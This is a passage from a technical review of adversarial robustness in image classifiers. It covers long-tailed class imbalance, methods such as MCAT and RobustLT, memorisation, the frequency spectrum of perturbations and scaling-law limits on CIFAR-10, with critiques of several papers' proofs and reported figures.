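| No correction | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 34.2 |
| Showing rare classes more often | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 34.4 |
| Balanced softmax in training | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% | 43.9 |
| Same correction at test time only | 74.3% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 43.8 |
| Rescaling the last layer by class size | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.6 |

The test-time correction is the most informative because it moves the decision boundary without changing the network's features. It raises clean accuracy by 12 percentage points, so the features must already have separated many tail images that the original boundary misclassified. But accuracy under AutoAttack rises by only 2.3 points, so most of the newly corrected images are close enough to the new boundary for an attack to push them back across it.

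The last row shows a gain of almost ten points under PGD but none under AutoAttack. Rescaling the last layer shrinks the scores, so the network's probabilities become nearly equal across classes. The gradient then pushes every image of a class in nearly the same direction, which makes PGD a weak attack. Many published figures for tail classes use only PGD, so a method that changes the scale of the scores can look better than it is.

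In the model of Cho and colleagues, the balanced softmax with τ = 1 puts the boundary halfway between the classes and makes them equally robust. With the same correction, however, their ResNet-18 was less robust in the tail, with 22.0% accuracy under PGD compared with 35.9% over all classes. Class difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the hard classes (birds, cats and deer) aren't among the five smallest. The remaining gap could come from how few images the tail classes have, which the model leaves out because it assumes unlimited data.

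### Getting more from the same images

Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines the balanced softmax with TRADES, class-dependent margins and a last layer whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector. Yue and colleagues added these components one at a time to standard adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT, adding only the balanced softmax, a version they call AT-BSL, gave 29.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The full RoBal gave 29.54% but took nearly twice as long to train.

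They also found robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test set falls late in training while the network keeps improving on the training set. This happens to RoBal too when it is trained with the learning-rate schedule described in its paper. RoBal had seemed immune because its published code cut the learning rate so sharply, to as little as 10⁻²⁶, that training effectively stopped.

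Random changes to the training images, such as rotation and altered colour, reduced the overfitting and raised AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2%. Earlier studies on balanced data had found that such changes alone didn't improve robustness. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to greater variety. Three of the changes lowered robustness when used alone, but adding them to eleven others raised it from 32.1% to 34.2%. This supports the idea that tail classes fare worse partly because they lack varied examples, although other classes benefited too.

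Other methods change how training treats the tail. REAT (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) weights classes differently when it generates adversarial examples and gives tail classes more of the network's feature space. *TAET* (2025) starts with a stabilising stage, then trains adversarially to even out performance across classes. It also criticises the field for reporting plain accuracy instead of the average over classes. The two measures are equal when every class has the same number of test examples, so this criticism matters only for unbalanced test sets.

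Cho and colleagues first train a teacher network on a balanced set, made by repeating tail images and dropping head images. They then train a second network on all the data with the balanced softmax, and also train its outputs on attacked images to match the teacher's outputs on the clean versions. The results below are for CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. The last column is the tail's accuracy under PGD divided by its clean accuracy.

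| Method | All classes, clean | All classes, PGD | Tail, clean | Tail, PGD | Correct tail answers that survive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.7% | 29.3% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 8% |
| AT-BSL | 68.4% | 35.9% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 35% |
| REAT | 68.3% | 36.0% | 69.5% | 29.1% | 42% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 38.9% | 73.8% | 36.9% | 50% |

With self-distillation, the tail is nearly as robust as the average class. The teacher is trained on no extra tail images, so much of the tail's weakness must come from how training uses the few available. Self-distillation beat RoBal, the best earlier method, by only 3.8 points in the tail when each network was tested at its most robust point in training. The headline gain of 20.3 points comes from comparing the networks at the end of training, when RoBal had fallen to 15.9%.

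### Low-density regions in feature space

In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) connect rare classes directly to low density. They argue that rare classes have too few examples to fill out their part of feature space, the space of the network's activations just before its last layer. In standard adversarial training, they say, attacks on images from these classes then drift into regions without data, and defending those regions is wasted effort. Their method, MCAT, is meant to keep the training attacks close to the data.

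For each class y, MCAT trains a small generator $G_y$ that turns random codes z into features of that class. The distance of a feature vector u from the class is

$$d_y(u) = \min_z \|u - G_y(z)\|_2^2$$

During training, the attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for leaving the class, where φ computes the features of an image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, d_y\big(\phi(x+\delta)\big)$$

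With λ = 0.1, the value Xian and colleagues use, a perturbation with loss 3.0 and distance 10 scores 2.0. One with loss 2.5 and distance 2 scores 2.3, so the attack selects it instead. The network therefore trains on slightly weaker attacks that stay closer to the class. MCAT also spreads the last layer's class vectors evenly, so that the vectors for head classes don't crowd those for tail classes.

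On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, a model trained with standard adversarial training correctly classified 11.2% of tail images under AutoAttack, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with MCAT. Xian and colleagues also tested the two parts separately.

| Version | Clean, overall | AutoAttack, overall | AutoAttack, tail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With the manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
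| With evenly spread class vectors | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full MCAT | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The baseline figures match those the paper gives elsewhere for TRADES. The penalty alone adds 3.7 points in the tail. The two parts raise overall clean accuracy by 0.2 and 0.4 points separately but by 6.2 together, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper lists the modified attack only for the full method, so the versions may also differ in ways the table doesn't show.

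Standard adversarial training's overall clean accuracy of 55.3% is also hard to reconcile with its average accuracy per class of 39.8%. The two would be equal on a test set with the same number of examples in each class. A test set as skewed as the training set could explain the gap, but Xian and colleagues say they follow earlier protocols, and Yue and colleagues use a balanced test set.

The baselines are also far higher than those in earlier work. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, Wu and colleagues used a larger network and measured 56.7% clean accuracy and 26.0% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training. Xian and colleagues report 83.2% and 45.2%. A skewed test set can't account for all of this, because their average per class on CIFAR-100-LT under AutoAttack is 15.6% at a ratio of 100, higher than the 13.6% that Yue and colleagues found at the much milder ratio of 10. The paper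 also gives MCAT's overall accuracy under AutoAttack as 34.6% in one table and 31.5% in another for the same data set and ratio. MCAT's improvements need to be replicated independently before they can support a claim about density.

### Whether the penalty measures density

The generators are another reason for doubt. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has five training images, while its generator has about 1.7 million weights. Xian and colleagues argue that features vary in fewer ways than pixels do, so a small sample is more informative, but a generator can still learn little about the shape of a class from five points.

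The generators' training rule, as printed, would remove the shape. It draws a random latent code and a random training image independently, then minimises the squared distance between the generated features and the image's features. The best output for every code is then the class average, so a perfectly trained generator would produce only that point. The implementation probably differs from the printed rule, because searching longer for the closest generated point improved the results, which couldn't happen if there were only one point.

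Even an accurate generator would measure distance from the image's own class, not density. An attack that gets an otter classified as a dog has to move the image's features away from those of other otters, but it may move them into a denser region, among thousands of dogs. Feinman's density detector had this problem on CIFAR-10, where most adversarial examples had a higher density in feature space than the original images. Xian and colleagues report that attacked tail images drift farther than attacked head images, but this could simply mean that attacks on tail images succeed more often.

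Their theory has gaps too. The first theorem guarantees an unchanged prediction if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)}{L}$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between two class vectors and L limits how fast the features can change. The proof assumes that the correct class leads by at least $\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)$ and shows that an attack can reduce this lead by 2Lε. That supports a budget only half as large as the theorem states. The assumed lead isn't guaranteed either. If an image's features lie exactly midway between two class vectors, neither class leads, however far apart the vectors are.

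According to the second theorem, MCAT's training objective is an upper bound on the ordinary robust loss, up to an error that shrinks as λ grows. But the proof adds the distance penalty, while the method subtracts it, and the claim fails when the penalty is subtracted. Suppose every on-manifold attack has loss 0 and every image has an off-manifold attack with loss 1 at distance 1. The robust loss is then 1. With λ = 10 or more, the penalty outweighs the off-manifold attack's loss, so MCAT's attack stays on the manifold and the recorded loss is 0.

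The proof also includes the argument that off-manifold attacks contribute little because natural images rarely lie off the manifold. This is a mistake, because how often natural images occur in a region doesn't determine how often attacks end there. Even if a region contains no natural images, an attacker may be able to reach it from every natural image.

### A separate budget for each class

In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present RobustLT, which attacks rare classes with larger perturbations than common ones during training. This pushes the decision boundary away from the rare classes.

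They start from a bound on the robust loss after T training steps:

$$\text{final robust loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, L_t \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\, D_t$$

The first term contains $L_t$, the loss after step t on attacks built just before that step. The second contains $D_t$, which grows with how much the attacks change from one step to the next, measured by how far one set of adversarial examples would have to move to match the other. The weights $r_t$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to T, and $R_t$ is their running total.

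For unbalanced data, Zhang and colleagues add the difference between the loss averaged over classes and the loss averaged over images. Suppose dogs outnumber otters 100 to 1, and attacks succeed on 40% of dogs and 90% of otters. The error is 40.5% averaged over images but 65% averaged over classes. Training reduces the average over images, which otters barely affect.

RobustLT sets the budget for class y to

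$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\epsilon$$

where $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class y, and P(y′) is the share of training images in class y′. The budget averages ε over the training images. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, with ε = 8/255 and α = 0.3, it is 5.6/255 for the largest class and about 12.9/255 for the smallest. RobustLT also raises all budgets gradually from zero, to keep the attacks from changing too abruptly early in training.

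The bound gives little support for this gradual start, because it holds for any choice of weights. If all the weight is on the last step, only the last change in the attacks matters. Unequal budgets have a clearer justification. Zhang and colleagues prove that they can balance two Gaussian classes, but only if the imbalance is mild enough relative to the distance between the classes. In the earlier example with two measurements and a ratio of 5, no pair of budgets would centre the boundary, even if training left the head class unattacked.

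RobustLT's gains are modest but fairly consistent. On CIFAR-10-LT, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 27.5% for standard adversarial training and from 34.6% to 37.5% for AT-BSL with varied training images. It made almost no difference to AWP, a method that also perturbs the network's weights. The baselines are close to those in earlier papers, which makes these results easier to trust than MCAT's.

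The tail classes gained more. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, accuracy under PGD in the smallest 80% of classes rose from 13.3% to 16.3% with standard adversarial training and from 18.8% to 23.3% with AT-BSL. But three add-ons not designed for long-tailed data also raised the 13.3% to between 15.0% and 15.4%, so adjusting the budget to class size accounts for only part of the gain.

### Rare examples within a class

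A class with thousands of images can still contain kinds of image that appear only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman treats a data set as a mixture of many kinds of example, whose frequencies have a long tail. He argues that a network then has to memorise single examples to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, and 5,000 rare kinds, such as hairless cats, each make up one in 50,000 natural images. Together they account for 10% of the test images. About 37% of these kinds will be missing from the training set, 37% will appear once, and the rest will appear more than once. If memorising one hairless cat lets the network recognise others, and the same holds for the other rare kinds, memorising all the kinds that appear once improves test accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. Useful unusual examples can't be distinguished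 in advance from mislabelled ones, so there is a reason to fit them all.

Feldman measures memorisation by how much including an example in the training set changes the chance of classifying it correctly:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ included}\big] - \Pr\big[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}\big]$$

A typical cat image has a memorisation score close to 0, because the network can learn to recognise it from other cat images. An image of a hairless cat that the network recognises only after training on it scores close to 1. Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training many networks on random subsets of standard data sets. They found memorised training images that helped networks classify similar-looking test images, as the theory predicts.

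This benefit doesn't seem to extend to robustness. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that memorising atypical images during adversarial training improved clean accuracy on atypical test images but hardly improved robustness on them. Fitting some atypical images even made the network worse on typical ones. In the earlier decomposition, memorisation raises clean accuracy and boundary error by nearly the same amount.

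A plausible reason is geometric. Adversarial training on one picture of a hairless cat teaches the network the right answer within distance ε of that picture, but a picture of a second hairless cat may be much farther away. To classify the second picture robustly, the network has to be right everywhere within ε of it, not just at the picture itself, and a single training example provides little information about such a large region.

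Memorisation can also create vulnerability around typical images. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network became vulnerable only as it fitted the wrong labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), by Dong, Xu and colleagues, links memorisation to robust overfitting. If a network bends its decision boundary around every rare example, typical images nearby may end up close to the boundary and become vulnerable too.

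### Whether spatial frequency is involved

The evidence on rare classes and rare examples doesn't show that fine detail is involved. Wu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues and Xian and colleagues didn't measure the spatial frequencies of their attacks, and MCAT's low-density regions lie in feature space, where distance has no fixed relation to frequency. The closest evidence comes incidentally from Yue and colleagues, who tested random changes to images. One of these changes alters sharpness, and hence the strength of fine detail, but it didn't improve robustness on its own.

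Lin and colleagues' comparison between frequency bands and classes is therefore still an analogy. It has some basis, since a rare class and a faint frequency both contribute little to the training loss. But the main problem for a rare class is that the decision boundary favours more common classes. The balanced softmax can correct this because each image has one label and the classes can be counted. Frequency bands are not alternative labels for an image, so there is no decision boundary between them to move.

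An experiment could test whether class rarity and frequency are connected by restricting attacks on CIFAR-10-LT to one frequency band at a time and comparing head and tail classes of similar difficulty. If rare classes are more vulnerable because the network has learned their fine detail badly, the gap in vulnerability between head and tail classes should be widest under high-frequency attacks. If the cause is a misplaced decision boundary, the gap should appear in whichever bands the network uses to tell the classes apart.

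## What adversarial training changes, and which view that favours

Adversarial training uses the same images and architecture as ordinary training and differs only in adding adversarial perturbations to the images, so comparing networks trained each way tests the rival views. If small kernels determine the spectrum of perturbations, the spectrum should change little. If perturbations follow the features a network uses, the spectrum should shift when those features change. If networks are fragile because they have learned fine detail badly, a robust network should have learned it better.

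### The move towards low frequencies

When Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies, as natural images do, whereas perturbations against an ordinary network spread their energy evenly across frequencies. Both networks were convolutional with small kernels, so the kernels alone can't determine the spectrum.

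The robust network also withstood most of the high-frequency waves that fooled the ordinary one, but it was more sensitive at the lowest frequencies. A similar trade-off appears when both networks classify images with common kinds of damage. These are some of the accuracies Yin and colleagues report, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
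|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |

Noise and blur mostly change high frequencies, while fog and altered contrast mostly change low ones. Accuracy fell almost twice as much on fog as on clean images, which fits a network that now depends on coarse shapes. The contrast result fits less well, because accuracy fell less on images with altered contrast than on clean ones. But Yin and colleagues cite an earlier test by Ford and colleagues in which accuracy on the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%, so the effect may depend on severity and on the network.

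Yin and colleagues then trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Disturbances with the same spectrum can affect a network very differently, as random noise and PGD perturbations do.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the shift in the network's weights. In the first layer of an adversarially trained network, neighbouring weights within a kernel were more alike than in an ordinary network. Such smooth kernels respond less to high frequencies. They judged the smoothness by eye from 3 × 3 kernels, and report that it is easier to see in architectures with 5 × 5 kernels.

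Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, divided the strength of the first layer's average output by the strength of the variation around that average. During training, this ratio rose from about 1 to 2.03 in an ordinary ResNet-20 and to 6.36 in an adversarially trained one. However, the average represents only frequency zero, and they measured it after a step that can add a constant to the whole output. The ratio could therefore rise without the network using coarse shapes any more than before.

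Their filtering test is better evidence. When they kept only the lowest half of the frequencies in each direction of the test images, the robust network's clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%. With a similar cut, the ordinary network of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues classified 27.45% of the images correctly. The two networks differ in more than their training, but the gap is very large.

The linear model used earlier, whose inputs are an image's cosine coefficients, suggests why adversarial training has this effect. Let $w^*_f$ be the correct weight at frequency f and S(f) the power of natural images there. Suppose training minimises the expected loss under the worst perturbation of a given Euclidean length. If the budget is large enough to change the solution at all, the best weight is

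$$w_f = \frac{S(f)}{S(f)+\mu}\; w^*_f$$

where μ is the same for every frequency and grows with the budget. If the power is 256 at frequency 1 and 1 at frequency 16, and μ is 16, the model keeps 94% of the first weight and 6% of the second. A weight at a faint frequency helps the attacker as much as any other but contributes little to accuracy, so it is the first to go.

The long-tailed spectrum thus helps to explain the shift, but not through under-fitting. In this model, the robust solution fits fine detail worse than the ordinary one. The results also support the view that perturbations follow features. The filtering test measures which frequencies the robust network uses without attacking it, and Yin and colleagues found the perturbations at those same frequencies.

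### Larger photographs

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues object to generalising from it. They repeated their sensitivity measurements on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the greatest sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, sensitivity was already greatest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further.

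Attacks confined to one frequency at a time gave a similar result. After adversarial training, low-frequency attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-10. On the other two data sets, adversarial training made networks more robust at every frequency, but they remained most vulnerable at the same frequencies as before.

This rules out a general switch from high to low frequencies, but adversarial training may still concentrate sensitivity at the lower frequencies a network already uses. An ordinary ImageNet network depends heavily on coarse shapes, so its sensitivity has less room to shift.

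### Training against chosen frequencies

Maiya and colleagues also changed which frequencies adversarial training covers. Their attack, DCT-PGD, takes the gradient of the loss, transforms it into cosine frequencies, sets the unwanted ones to zero and transforms it back. With a limit on each pixel value, one step is

$$\delta_f = \alpha\;\mathrm{sgn}\Big(D^{-1}\big(D(\nabla_x L)\odot M\big)\Big)$$

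Here D is the cosine transform, and the mask M is 1 for the chosen frequencies and 0 for the rest. The network trains on these perturbations instead of unrestricted ones.

They first divided the spectrum into four equal bands and trained one network against attacks in each band. They then trained 64 networks per data set, each against attacks at a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. Each network was robust at the frequency used in its training. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected against fewer.

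The success of low-frequency training agrees with the results of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Yin and colleagues' network, trained on fog-like noise, became more robust to low-frequency waves but failed to handle fog itself, which Maiya and colleagues didn't test.

In another experiment, all four bands contributed to the perturbation, with budgets in the proportions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. When the low bands had the largest budgets, the resulting network was close to one trained with standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was better on every data set except CIFAR-10 when the high bands had the largest budgets.

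A single parameter λ then let them vary the balance between the lower and upper halves of the spectrum:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally increased robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy, but at λ = 0.9 robustness on ImageNet fell sharply. Maiya and colleagues attribute this drop to neglecting the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because a high λ leaves out fine detail that matters for that dataset.

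The parameter λ changes the strength of the training attack as well as its spectrum. At λ = 0.5, a pixel value doesn't move when the two signs disagree, so if the signs are unrelated, a step has half the energy of one at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Comparing low and high values of λ is therefore safer than interpreting the exact shape of the curve.

Even so, the contrast between data sets is hard to explain if high frequencies are the general source of vulnerability. Defending low frequencies on ImageNet increases robustness more and reduces clean accuracy more, as one would expect if attackers change the same coarse features that the network depends on most.

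### Suppressing fine detail or learning it better

Adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies, and this has led to opposite recommendations. One is to suppress fine detail further, since robust networks already depend on it less. The other is to teach networks to use fine detail safely, since adversarial training may have made them overlook useful information in it.

Wang and colleagues tested suppression by applying their kernel smoothing to both an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. The table gives their results with ρ = 1, the strongest smoothing. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

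| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing makes the robust network perform worse at the perturbation budget used in training. It helps only against larger perturbations, and even that gain may partly reflect a failure of the attack. The smoothed ordinary network is as accurate at a budget of 0.09 as at 0.06, although the larger budget should let the attack fool it more often. Smoothing adds eight neighbours to each weight, which makes a kernel's response to a flat area about nine times as large. This could inflate the network's scores until the gradient rounds to zero, the failure that AutoAttack was designed to avoid.

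The filtering test by Huang and colleagues has a similar weakness. Removing the upper half of the frequencies raised their robust network's accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 46.1%. But removing only the few highest frequencies raised its accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack from 39.8% to 61.1%. A filter that slight is unlikely to make a network much more robust. The attack was probably computed without the filter and stopped just beyond the decision boundary, so filtering pushed the images back across it.

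They also smoothed the weights of compressed networks, which store each weight in a few bits. With two bits, accuracy under PGD rose from 32.7% to 40.5%, which they count as a gain in robustness. But clean accuracy also rose, from 57.1% to 70.4%, and about 57% of correct answers survived the attack with or without smoothing.

Although these results seem to favour suppressing fine detail, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching robust networks to use it. They argue that the networks fail to learn fine detail because the training perturbations change at every step, and that learning it would make them more robust. But they infer this from the fact that robust networks make little use of fine detail, which could be the reason they are robust.

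Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) start from the same observation in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*. When they added frequencies back to filtered images step by step, an adversarially trained network soon stopped improving. To correct this, they insert a module into the network that separates the high-frequency part of a layer's features from the rest, reworks it and adds it back. They also include an extra term in the loss that encourages the network to use that part.

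Zhang and colleagues report robustness comparable to or better than leading methods with little extra computation. They also show that, with their module, the high-frequency part of an image makes the network more confident in the right answer. This confirms that the module changes which frequencies the network uses, but the extra layers might have improved robustness even without this change. Applying the same module to the low-frequency features would separate these effects. BaSS, the other prominent attempt to teach networks fine detail, leaves a similar doubt because its test images may have been processed too.

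The linear model suggests that both remedies can go wrong. For a given budget, the best weight at each frequency lies between zero and the weight that ordinary training approaches. Smoothing a network that has already adapted to its budget may push the weights too low, which would explain the losses Wang and colleagues found. Increasing the weights helps only if adversarial training left them below their best values, and no experiment described here shows that it did.

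### Fewer noise images that look like cats

The view that adversarial examples lie where natural images are improbable makes a different prediction. A robust network should be less willing to assign meaningless images to a class. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

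$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one principal direction. If the images vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network. It fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. The natural images of one class have a ratio of about 10. Images accepted by the ordinary network looked like noise. For the most robust networks, a few images from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

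Salvatore and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are fragile because the set of images they classify as cats fills so much of the space that every other image lies near it. But part of the correlation comes from their method, which starts from random noise and changes it until the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the finished images are almost the same as the noise, which varies in every direction, so a fragile network gets a high ratio simply because it is fragile.

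The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. They give correctly classified test images a probability of only about 60% to 70%, so the threshold excludes many real photographs, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer.

The recognisable horses are harder to attribute to the search method, since it started from noise and did not favour natural images. They suggest that networks learn something about the space around the data from adversarial training, as the low-density view predicts. This learning is far from complete, because even the most robust networks confidently accept many images that no person would.

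### Whether robust learning needs more images

Adversarial training may fall short because CIFAR-10 is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with d values follows a normal distribution centred on a vector that depends on the label:

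$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The learner has to estimate θ from examples. If σ is no larger than a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. But when σ is of that size, any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples to withstand changes of up to ε in every value. With fewer, its robust accuracy is hardly better than guessing. The gap grows with the number of inputs, and a more powerful network can't close it.

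Suppose each input has 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A classifier that uses one training example as its estimate of θ gets about 98% of new inputs right. If an attacker can shift every value by 0.5, the classifier gets almost none right, because the attacker can make all the errors in the estimate add up, while on ordinary inputs they mostly cancel. Averaging ten examples to estimate θ raises accuracy under attack to about 93%, and averaging 25 raises it above 99.9%.

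The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, with a slight bias that depends on the label. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 removes a small perturbation, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues compare this case to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

For CIFAR-10, researchers have tried to supply the missing images with generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, with the formula

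$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains. Both B and E depend on the quality of the images, so a larger set of poor images eventually stops helping.

According to the formula, earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The previous record-holder of the same type had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. With a larger network and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

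These figures are far above the roughly 54% that adversarial training achieves with a large network and only the original images, although network size and training methods account for some of the difference. They fit the idea that robust learning needs more examples, but the diffusion model that made most of the generated images learned from the same 50,000 photographs. It can't add information about natural images beyond what those photographs and its own design contain.

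Schmidt and colleagues' limit applies to any method that uses a fixed set of examples, including training a generator on them first. So if generated images help this much, CIFAR-10 must already have contained enough information to train more robust models than earlier methods produced. Self-distillation improved robustness on rare classes without any new images, which led to a similar conclusion for those classes.

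### The errors that remain

Progress has slowed since 2024. The best-defended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.6 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues achieved. Their formula predicts slow gains from further scaling and then a plateau near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that plateau would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class processors. Scale may help language models even less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger language models aren't consistently more robust.

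The plateau is an extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could move it. Bartoldson and colleagues still argue that some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the attack can change what an image shows. They gave the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They counted the other 727 as invalid.

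If we assume people would recognise every attacked image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The attack explains only part of the 9.5-point shortfall from perfect accuracy. The three people were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions of the images the network got wrong, which implies that they missed roughly 11% of these even without an attack. Those mistakes account for about 3 of the 9.5 points.

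Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's failures. Of the 2,629, 1,902 were on images that counted as valid, and the network misclassified 632 images even without an attack. Removing the invalid images raises its accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

In 39% of the invalid images, most people confidently chose the same wrong class as the network. Perturbations made against an ordinary network rarely have this effect at 8/255, because they look like noise. A robust network depends more on coarse shapes, so an attacker has to alter those, which can make a horse look like a different animal if the picture is small enough. The benchmark still labels the image "horse", so it counts a network as wrong for giving the same answer as people.
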